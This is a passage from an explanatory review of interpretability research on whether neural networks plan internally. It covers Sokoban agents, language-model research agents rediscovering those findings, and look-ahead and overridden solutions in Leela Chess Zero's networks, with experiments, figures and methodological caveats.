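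Some behaviour is also unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The account doesn't cover how it switches between them. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan wins for no apparent reason. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the two are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

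### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues tracked how the plans decoded by their probes changed from one pass to the next. Arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once, and they concluded that this resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". In some of their examples, the agent plans a short route that won't work and replaces it with a longer one, or changes which box will go to which target. They treat these changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires, and describe this part of their analysis as qualitative.

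In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that FAR AI's network does not search, and marked the conclusion "low confidence". They too saw plans change, but found no rival plans present at the same time. A probe for the value of a plan failed. They also found no correlation between how much thinking time a level needed and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on it. The rest of their evidence was compatible with either search or the gradual improvement of one plan.

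The later study of the same network found competing routes active at the same time on the same square. The 2024 probes were poorly suited to detecting them. The probes were trained on what the agent eventually did, so a rejected route counted as an error, and their training data left out the first five steps of each episode. In the level with two equal routes, the network had settled on one by the third step.

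With that settled, most ingredients of a search have some counterpart in the network:

| Ingredient | Counterpart in the network |
|---|---|
| Several candidates | Rival routes for a box, active together |
| A rule for where each move leads | Kernels that extend a path to the next square and stop at walls |
| An evaluation | The strength of a path's activations |
| A choice | Suppression of the weaker direction |
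| The state of the whole board after each candidate | None found, since each box has its own path |

The remaining dispute is mostly about the third row. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activation strength works like a value function, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the stronger path wins. But their own experiment shows that it is far from an estimate of reward. They built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route drawn. The longer route won because it reached the target in a straight line, which gave it a stronger activation there. When the long route was missing three squares instead of two, the short route won.

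The network therefore favours whichever route connects first, or the most strongly connected route if several connect at the same time. It usually favours short routes, but only because they take fewer updates to complete. In this level, the long route needs six more pushes, which would reduce the reward by at least 0.6 points at 0.1 points per step, but the activations did not reflect this.

The 2024 definition requires a search to compare the predicted outcomes of several plans and select the most valuable. Nobody has shown that the network does this. But breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, wouldn't meet the definition either, because it explores outwards from the start and returns the first route that reaches the goal. If breadth-first search counts as search, so does the network's planning for a single box, which can also back out of dead ends. There is much weaker evidence that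 the network compares complete solutions, with all four boxes in place. That evidence consists mainly of the cases in which Bush and colleagues saw boxes change targets.

The 2025 paper goes further and describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal optimization. According to the paper, the learned objective ignores the cost of each step, which the training reward includes. This claim depends on accepting activation strength as a value. One could equally describe the preference for connected routes as a by-product of how paths grow, with no separate objective behind it.

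A better test would use a box with two routes that connect at the same moment and with equal strength, one of which blocks a second box's only way through. If the network evaluates consequences for the whole level, the blocking route should weaken when the second box's path reaches the squares where the two overlap, and erasing that path should restore the route. If the blocking route is weak from the first pass and erasing the second box's path changes nothing, the network has probably learned to recognise a bad layout. If the agent takes the blocking route about half the time, its evaluation may not extend beyond one box's dead ends. FAR AI's released weights and the channel labels are enough to run this test.

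### Shallower networks and another game

If a path grows by about one square per layer, a network with few layers should be able to finish its plan over several steps, provided that it remembers what it has drawn so far. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained new Sokoban agents that bear on this. They varied the number of layers while keeping the computation per step roughly constant, and compared agents that carry their memory from one step to the next with agents that start afresh each time. Unlike a DRC(3,3), these networks go through their layers only once per step. The table gives the share of 1,000 unfiltered test levels solved at the largest computing budget, after 50 million training steps:

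| Layers | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

They then trained probes like those Bush and colleagues had used to predict the agent's direction at each square. They set the probes' thresholds so that about 93% of the predicted directions were correct, and measured what share of the agent's future path the probes recovered. At the start of a level, the probes recovered more of the four-layer agent's path than of the two-layer agent's, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps. A one-layer agent also narrowed the gap with an eight-layer agent but didn't close it.

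One would expect this if the shallower agents continue their planning from step to step. But Anokhin and colleagues did not edit the plans, and they probed only the agent's direction, which had the weaker effect on behaviour in FAR AI's network. They also used the best of three seeds for each depth and only the 906 levels that all four agents solved, so the result applies to successful planning by good agents.

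Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a small grid version of the arcade game. This evidence is weaker than the Sokoban results. It appears in an appendix, and their main demonstrations that plans control behaviour all come from Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### AI agents set to rediscover the plan

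In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) also used the Sokoban result to test automated research. They ran the test in Station, an environment in which six language-model agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. They gave the agents the game and a trained Sokoban network, and asked whether such a network forms internal plans. They withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues and turned off web access.

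Before the runs, Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8%, over three runs. Two other automated research systems, given at least as much time for experiments, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Station's score fell to 57.9% without the supervising agent and the agents' regular reviews of their own work, which both discourage agents from abandoning a difficult direction.

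The agents recovered 99.1% of the findings about probing, 63.9% of those about how the plan develops and 60.5% of those about interventions. They did not rediscover that the network plans from both ends. This is only weak evidence that the network doesn't, since the agents may never have run the right analysis. However, this finding also required the most interpretation from the human researchers.

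A language model graded the reports, and its judgments matched those of one of the original Sokoban researchers in 64 of 66 cases. The scores call for caution for two reasons. First, some of the models may have been trained on the Sokoban paper, which came out in April 2025, since their knowledge cutoffs run from January 2025 to January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the other systems and direct questioning failed to produce most of the findings, and that reports earned credit only for claims they supported with experiments. Second, the grading rewards following the original method. One of the 11 parts requires steering the agent onto the longer route in specially designed levels, so a team that had discovered the path channels instead would have earned nothing for that part.

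The agents did propose other lines of research, 24 of which didn't overlap with the original findings. One of the Sokoban paper's authors gave three quarters of these a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, because they focused on minor details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

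## Leela Chess Zero: testing an open chess network for look-ahead

Volunteers built the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) to win games, so researchers can use it to test whether look-ahead also develops in a strong network that, unlike the Sokoban networks, was not trained for planning research. Jenner and colleagues found good evidence that it does, at least in some positions, and later studies of Leela build on their work.

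### The engine and its networks

Leela is an open reproduction of AlphaZero, a chess program whose weights DeepMind has not released. Volunteers donate computing time to generate games and train networks, and the project publishes the networks for anyone to download.

Leela's early networks were convolutional. Each layer passed information only between neighbouring squares, so information needed at least seven layers to travel from one corner of the board to the opposite one. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) says that these networks often missed ideas involving distant squares. In 2022 the developers introduced their first transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which any square can draw on any other within a single layer.

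The most studied of these transformers, T82, has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a piece of text. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. This is convenient for researchers, who can look for information about a move to h4 among the numbers for h4. T82 is no longer the strongest Leela network. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer design that added over 100 points to the engine's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength.

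The 15 layers feed a policy head and a value head. The value head estimates how likely the player to move is to win, draw or lose. The policy head scores a move using only the last layer's output for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

The full engine plays by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The policy guides which moves the search explores, and the value head estimates the result from each position it reaches. Leela's developers then train the policy to match the move probabilities that the search produces. For example, if the policy gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it forces mate and gives it 80%, training moves the policy towards 80% in that position. T82 learned this way from searches guided by an earlier network.

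The Sokoban agents learned only from their rewards, whereas T82 learned from the results of a search that used the exact rules of chess. T82's training therefore encouraged it more directly to work out future moves. Its input also lists, for each square, the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. Look-ahead is therefore less surprising in Leela than in a model-free agent.

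When the search is running, the engine looks ahead because the program around the network tries out moves. To find out what the network does by itself, researchers switch the search off, show the network one position and take the move it gives the highest probability. The network still plays very well. A bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

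### Puzzles that a weaker network can't solve

In many chess positions, a strong player can recognise a good move at a glance. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where a glance was unlikely to be enough, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so White's first move is move 1, Black's reply is move 2 and White's next is move 3.

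In one of the test puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move looks bad to anyone who hasn't noticed the rook move.

To find puzzles like this automatically, they used Little Demon 2, a Leela network with 390,000 parameters, fewer than 1 for every 250 in T82. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

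- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves in the best line, so each was hard to find.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%, so the researchers knew which line to look for inside it.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the third move did not depend on an unpredictable choice.

This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues report that their early results on ordinary puzzles were noisy and became cleaner once they removed the puzzles that the weaker network could solve.

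The researchers also used the weaker network, Little Demon 2, to prepare altered positions for activation patching. Each alteration had to change the best move without making the change obvious. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered positions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept alterations that cut T82's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly lowered Little Demon 2's. From these, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the alteration affects h6, which must be empty for the rook to check the king from h4.

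T82 normally takes the last eight board positions as input, so the researchers would have had to invent a plausible history for every position they altered. Instead, they fine-tuned the network to play the same way without the history. It remained as strong as before, and some attention heads they had already examined seemed to keep their functions.

### Patching the square of a later move

Jenner and colleagues then ran T82 on each original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct first move:

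log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the move. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, since it was the only difference in the input. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the policy head computes the move's score partly from that square. The researchers expected both effects. In the middle layers, the most important square was often the one where the *third* move would land, which they had not expected.

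In layer 10, patching that square lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. If the network gives the correct move a probability of 50%, its log odds are 0. Lowering them by 1.88 makes the odds e^−1.88, or about 0.15 to 1, which is a probability of 0.15 / 1.15 = 13%. A move that started at 90% would fall to 58%.

As a demanding comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to 37%.

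In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes from h6 in an early layer to h4 in the middle layers and g6 near the end. The network's choice of the knight move depends on what it has stored at h4, even though that square is empty in the position it receives and stays empty until White's second turn.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

If information on h4 affects a move to g6, the transformer's attention heads must have carried it from one square to the other. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other. With 64 squares, each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for a position.

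Patching the output of one attention head at a time showed that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time".

They then set only that weight to zero, which in the knight puzzle would cut the link from h4 to g6. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. This is a striking effect for a single weight, since the network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network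 must often get the information to the first move's square in other ways or not need it.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move. Of the 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about which squares it would attack from there.

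To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking the information leaving h4 in the rook heads, except to d4. They measured the effect only on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, which excludes the knight puzzle, because these left more to work out after the third move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, had little effect.

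This result covers a much larger share of puzzles than the L12H12 result, and the comparison with other pieces makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The heads probably also have simpler functions, such as identifying which pieces currently attack a square. Lc0's developers found similar heads in BT4, a later network, including one that marks which of the opponent's pieces can move to a given square. That head sometimes makes mistakes, such as marking a knight as able to reach a square that only a bishop could reach from the knight's position.

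### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results show that the third move's landing square matters, but not that the network's activations identify it as that square. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to pick it out from all 64. They gave the probe a form similar to L12H12's own calculation. Let g be the square where the first move lands, which researchers can read from the policy, and let h_g and h_y be the activations for g and for a candidate square y. Leaving out a constant, the score for y is:

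score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g)

The probe learns two matrices, U and V, which each reduce 768 activations to a list of 32 numbers. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers. If g6 gave (2, 1), h4 gave (3, 0) and e5 gave (1, 1), then h4 would score 6 and e5 would score 3. If these were the only candidates, the probe would give h4 a probability of 95%. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece moves from, which is d4 in this puzzle.

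On held-out puzzles, the first probe did best after layer 12, where it reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on the copy of T82 with random weights. This rules out the possibility that the probe predicts the move entirely by itself. It doesn't show how well a small network trained directly on these puzzles could predict the third move. That would be a harder baseline to beat, because the puzzles have a lot in common and a small network might learn to exploit that.

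Researchers also haven't shown that they can use the probe to steer Leela. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms the network's play, but so do random changes of similar size. His group had not managed to make Leela choose a different planned move by adding a vector from the probe. In this respect the evidence is weaker than for Sokoban, where researchers could edit a plan and predict the new behaviour.

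### What the releases supplied

The study depended on several releases, not just T82's weights:

| Released by | Item | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Leela project | T82 | The network under test |
| Leela project | Little Demon 2 | Finding hard puzzles and subtle alterations |
| Lichess | Puzzles with their best lines | Knowing which future moves to look for |
| Jenner and colleagues | T82 fine-tuned to use only the current board | Altering a position without inventing its history |
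| Jenner and colleagues | T82 with random weights | A baseline for the probe |

HumanCompatibleAI's *leela-interp* repository links to the fine-tuned T82, the copy with random weights, Little Demon 2, and the puzzles before and after filtering. It also contains the experiment scripts and a notebook for people starting new projects. Each script takes at most a few hours on a fast GPU, but the probing script needs about 70 GB of memory unless the user stores activations on disk or uses fewer puzzles. Lichess puts its puzzles in the public domain and Leela's code has an open-source licence, but Jenner and colleagues found no stated licence for the network weights. A separate toolkit, lczerolens, loads and converts other official Leela networks.

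### Look-ahead or a learned pattern?

Jenner and colleagues claim only that T82 looks ahead in some positions. They selected puzzles that T82 solves and a weaker network doesn't, and Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions. Even some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always takes place, but often makes no difference because simpler rules already give the right answer.

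The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the final puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% of the original set. When the researchers analysed the other 17% separately, most of the effects were weaker. The most striking result, for L12H12, applies mainly to sacrifices. It was reversed in the other 17%, where zeroing the single weight did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095.

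The researchers also don't know what algorithm connects these parts. One reader argued that T82 might only be recognising patterns that span several moves. After enough training games, it could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach h4, unless an enemy piece guards h4 or can block on h6. A network that had learned this pattern would also need information about h4, so patching that square would make it play worse too. On this view, look-ahead differs from pattern recognition in whether the network can handle combinations that weren't in its training games.

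Jenner replied that there is a continuum between memorising one pattern and running a general algorithm, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. For example, a rule might apply only to rooks on h4, to any rook on that file, or to any piece giving mate along a line. The piece-movement heads are evidence against the narrowest kind of memorisation, because the same heads matter across many puzzles. But they don't show how well the network would do on a new type of combination.

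The reader's follow-up experiment, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), tested T82 on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. T82 found the first move in slightly more than half of them. If it had done so by calculating the forced mate, its value head should have given a winning probability close to 100%. But in the mating problems it solved, the average was about 40%, regardless of the mate's length, compared with about 30% in those it failed.

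This is good evidence that T82 often finds the right move in such problems without working out the whole mate. Jenner thinks the problems were so hard that the network often got the first move right by luck, which the filter with Little Demon 2 was meant to prevent. Jenner and colleagues had also repeated their patching tests using the value head's estimate of winning and got similar results, so in their puzzles the third move's square affects both the chosen move and the estimated result. The two studies are compatible if the network looks a few moves ahead in some tactical positions and relies on patterns in harder ones.

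The reader had also proposed a sharper test, which would require training a new network. The network would be trained to play one type of mating combination, but that type would be left out when training it to predict whether a position leads to mate. A network that looks ahead could still predict the mate by following the moves to the final position, while one that relies on a learned pattern should fail. Jenner expected that if the two predictions shared most of the network, even a network without general look-ahead would succeed on a narrow type of mate. The test would therefore need a broad type of mate to be informative.

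None of these experiments shows what goal Leela has. Jenner wrote that the results could not distinguish a network trying to win from one pursuing something merely correlated with winning.

### How far ahead, and how many lines?

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. Cruz reused the fine-tuned network and most of the code, and ran all the experiments in two days on one consumer graphics card.

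Patching showed that the landing square of the fifth move affects the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe predicted its square only slightly better than the same probe did on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The count includes both players' turns, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

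The opponent's moves had no strong direct effect in any type of puzzle where they landed on squares not shared with other moves. Probes could still identify those squares from the network's activations, so the network may use the information less directly or not at all.

The size of the effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz labelled each puzzle by numbering the squares where its moves land, in order of first appearance. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares, and in a 122, the third move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

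Patching the third move's square had the strongest effect in puzzles of type 112, a weaker one in type 123 and the weakest in type 122. Cruz found the same order for the fifth move's square when grouping puzzles by the pattern of the third, fourth and fifth moves. The effect was strong in 11223, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the solver then plays elsewhere. It was barely visible in 11233, where the fifth move is a recapture. Perhaps a recapture is so natural that the network doesn't need to compute it in advance.

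L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first's in some of these puzzles. This suggests that the network uses some of the same components at different distances, instead of separate patterns for each. But in some puzzles, such as the 12334 ones, the head didn't behave as the rule predicts. L12H12 also mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines. In 122 and 123 puzzles with only three moves, no single head had a strong effect.

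To test whether T82 represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a high probability to one continuation after each. The two lines also had to involve different squares, and neither could end in mate. About 600 of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

With the two lines labelled A and B, patching the square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A, as expected. Patching the square of B's *third* move often did so too, and the same was true with the lines reversed. The network therefore seems to hold information about the continuation of both lines at once, including the one it doesn't choose. The evidence is more limited than for a single line, since the four puzzle types Cruz shows contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

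The result shows that each move's score depends on what would follow it, but the only comparison it requires is between the final scores. The policy's probabilities add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move makes A more likely. The network is doing a rudimentary form of search if those scores reflect how well each line turns out, but not if they reflect how closely each line matches a familiar pattern. Cruz says the experiments can't determine which is the case.

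Jenner described a small unpublished test that avoids the problem with the probabilities. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, the group interfered with the network's information about one of them, and the value head still predicted a win. When they interfered with both, the predicted chance of winning fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The value head doesn't divide its probabilities among moves, so something in the network must combine the two lines in a way that lets either one suffice. A claim of search needs this kind of evidence, but the group struggled to find enough suitable puzzles for a proper experiment. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which breaks the network's layers into simpler parts, and also report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that Leela processes several moves in parallel.

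Cruz noticed that attention head L12H12 often connects the squares of the winning line even when the T82 network rates another move higher. The network can therefore represent a solution and still choose the wrong move, which studies limited to puzzles the network solves could not show.

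## Leela Chess Zero: solutions found and then overridden

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) collected thousands of puzzles in which T82 seems to find the right move partway through its layers and then outputs a different one.

### Reading a move from every layer

In each layer, an attention part moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. Both add their results to each square's 768 numbers, which the policy head normally receives only after the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to find out what the network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the outputs of all layers after that one to zero and passed the result to the policy head.

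The network also rescales its activations after every addition, so the researchers kept that step for the layers they skipped but dropped the constants those layers add. Keeping the rescaling constants instead changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

A middle layer's move is artificial, since nothing reads a move from there in normal play. To check that the readings meant something, the researchers had the policies from different layers play a tournament against each other. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

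| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The readings are meaningful, because playing strength rises with depth. Most of the rise comes in the early and late layers, with little change between layers 5 and 11. The last layer adds about 600 rating points, enough to score roughly 97% against the layer before it.

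The network doesn't converge on its move gradually. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves is only weakly related to the final ranking. In one puzzle that T82 solves, the top move is the winning knight check at layer 6, a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move at layer 12. The knight check then returns to the top and ends with a probability of 87.5%.

### Puzzles solved and then lost

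The researchers filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept those in which the right first move was the top choice at some earlier layer and not at the output. They also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could finish the line if the first move was played for it. They call the remaining 8,648 puzzles "forgotten". The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

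In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force mate on the next move. Layer 12 gives this capture a probability of 88.3%, layer 13 gives it 30.6%, and the final output gives it 5.8%. The network's top choice is to move the queen back to c8, at 37.0%.

This puzzle also shows a weakness in the definition, because a solution can be the top choice in an early layer without the network having computed the answer. The capture was already the top choice after layer 0, with 46%. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the solutions to forgotten puzzles are captures. The end of the network provides stronger evidence. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still the top choice after the last layer's attention part, so the final feed-forward part must displace it.

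The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, but the filters favour sacrifices. In a fairer comparison using 10,000 ordinary puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones. T82 replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of the filtered collection.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move T82 chose. These estimates come from making each move on the board and running the network again. In the queen puzzle, the estimated chance of winning is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it. Across all forgotten puzzles, it averages 21.6% before the solution and 75.6% after it. The 97.0% therefore shows that T82 can recognise the better position when given it as input, but it doesn't show that T82 had recognised the win when it chose its move.

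The low estimates before the move are consistent with the value head's training, in which it learns to predict game results, including the effects of bad moves. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the estimates after every legal move, weighting each by the policy's probability of playing it, and got 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%.

### Does look-ahead still work in these puzzles?

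One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in forgotten puzzles. To check this, the researchers repeated the three main tests from Jenner and colleagues' study. They could still measure effects on the right move because T82 gives it some probability even when it rates another move higher.

- **Patching:** The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, its effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square.
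- **Attention:** In more than 10% of puzzles, removing the single L12H12 weight that connects the third move's square to the first's lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5.
- **Probing:** A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

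These results make a general failure of look-ahead unlikely, but they don't establish that look-ahead initially ranked the right move first, since a simple preference for captures could have done that. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move ranked first at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights together did so in 9.8%. When they also removed the corresponding weight in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a similar control.

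Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the earlier solution in a substantial minority of these puzzles. The share could be higher, because the information may also travel by other routes. In the other puzzles, the move that the late layers discarded may have ranked first for a simpler reason than look-ahead.

### Steering against safe play

Forgotten solutions tend to be risky-looking attacking moves replaced by quiet ones. Sandmann and colleagues propose that T82 has learned a preference for safe play, which usually helps but overrides the right move in these positions. They use "safe" broadly, to include keeping material and avoiding sacrifices.

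To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish 8, an older chess engine that scores positions with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its policy would change a concept's score on average:

preference = Σ (probability of a move × change in the score after that move)

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the late layers gave increasing weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and decreasing weight to moves that make threats.

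This shift might accompany the lost solutions without causing them, so the researchers tried to reverse it. They calculated which change to a layer's activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations on all 64 squares in the opposite direction. The push was large, about half the typical size of the activations. Pushing at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, T82 solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

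The group also tested several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards the quiet move | Ran the search that produces Leela's training targets | The target gave the solution 93.1% on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of puzzles |
| Any disturbance would help | Steered in 50 random directions | Much smaller improvement |
| The researchers tuned the steering to these puzzles | Chose the settings on separate puzzles | 71.7% still recovered |
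| It is a quirk of T82 | Read the layers of four other Leela networks | All of them lost solutions too |
| Steering only favours captures, checks and sacrifices | Compared 31 Stockfish concepts | Three of the four safety concepts helped more than this would predict |

The first row is the most important. Training on these positions would have pushed Leela's network towards the solution, so the training objective doesn't reinforce the error.

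The steering result is harder to interpret because puzzles reward aggressive play. In the ordinary set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that T82 had not solved at any layer, so it does more than restore solutions the network had found and lost. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles suggests that steering works better when there is a solution to restore, although the puzzles that no layer solved may also be harder.

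Steering much earlier in the network, at layer 2, gives better evidence for an override. The intermediate readings on the recovered puzzles hardly changed, and about three quarters of the improvement in the right move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. This is the expected result if steering weakened a late override, but not if it helped the network find the solution earlier.

There is strong evidence that T82's last layers discard correct moves, and a preference for safe play is the best-supported cause. But nobody has found the part of the final layer that implements this preference, and Stockfish's formulas are only stand-ins for whatever T82 represents. The group tested steering only on T82, so it isn't known whether the same preference explains why the other four networks lose correct moves.

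The final layer is still useful, since the policy read from layer 13 picks the right move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that T82 solves. Search corrects most of the errors with little computation. With a budget of 8 positions, the full engine finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 128 positions it does so in 92.0%.

### Breaking a network into features

Sandmann and colleagues tested a suspected cause, while Lin and colleagues tried to break down the computation of a whole network, BT4, to see what influenced each move. BT4 is a later Leela network, also with 15 layers but with 1,024 numbers per square. Without search, it solves 99.6% of Lichess puzzles with a mate in one and 70.7% of those with a mate in five.

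Individual neurons are hard to interpret because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a replacement for a layer's feed-forward part that is easier to read. Researchers train it to produce the same output from the same input, but make it do so through a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once:

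output ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Here z is how active a feature is, and d is the fixed direction it adds to the square's numbers. Each BT4 transcoder has 16,384 features, with 30 active on each square. Because so few are active, each one is more likely to stand for something a person can name.

Attention heads have a similar problem. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the few large heads in a language model's attention layer with thousands of tiny ones, each of which moves a single number between positions and writes it in a single direction. About a quarter of the tiny heads did work that the original model had spread across several heads. Someone studying the original heads one at a time could easily miss this work.

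In BT4, each tiny head counts as a feature. Its activation on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the number it reads on square j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that i pays to j. If a feature on h7 pays attention of 0.8 to d3 and reads a 5 there, d3 contributes 4. Researchers can therefore see which squares a feature's information came from.

The replacements account for more than 60% of the variance in every layer's output, but the attention replacements do noticeably worse in the middle layers. Anything the replacements miss can't appear in an explanation built from their features.

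### Tracing the reasons for a move

To explain a move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a reasoning pathway:

1. They remove each active feature in turn and measure how the move's probability changes. With 30 features per square in each of 30 replaced parts, there can be up to 57,600 to test.
2. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 in their main example.
3. They remove each of these again and measure how later features respond. They draw a link wherever a later feature changes by more than 10%.

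They make these changes in BT4 itself and use the replacements only to decide what to remove, so the effects are on the real network. But removing one feature at a time underestimates the effect of any feature that has a near-duplicate elsewhere.

A pathway can be interpreted correctly only if its features are labelled accurately. The researchers labelled features by looking at the squares where they were most active. They then tested some of the labels against rules of chess, measuring precision (how often the rule holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule holds).

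| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares an opponent's rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Low recall may mean that the network divides a concept among several narrower features. Low precision is more worrying, because it means the feature is often active when its label doesn't apply. The labels for pieces and their movement are generally reliable, but several tactical labels are only rough descriptions. The researchers chose which features to list, so the figures don't measure how many of BT4's features have a clear meaning.

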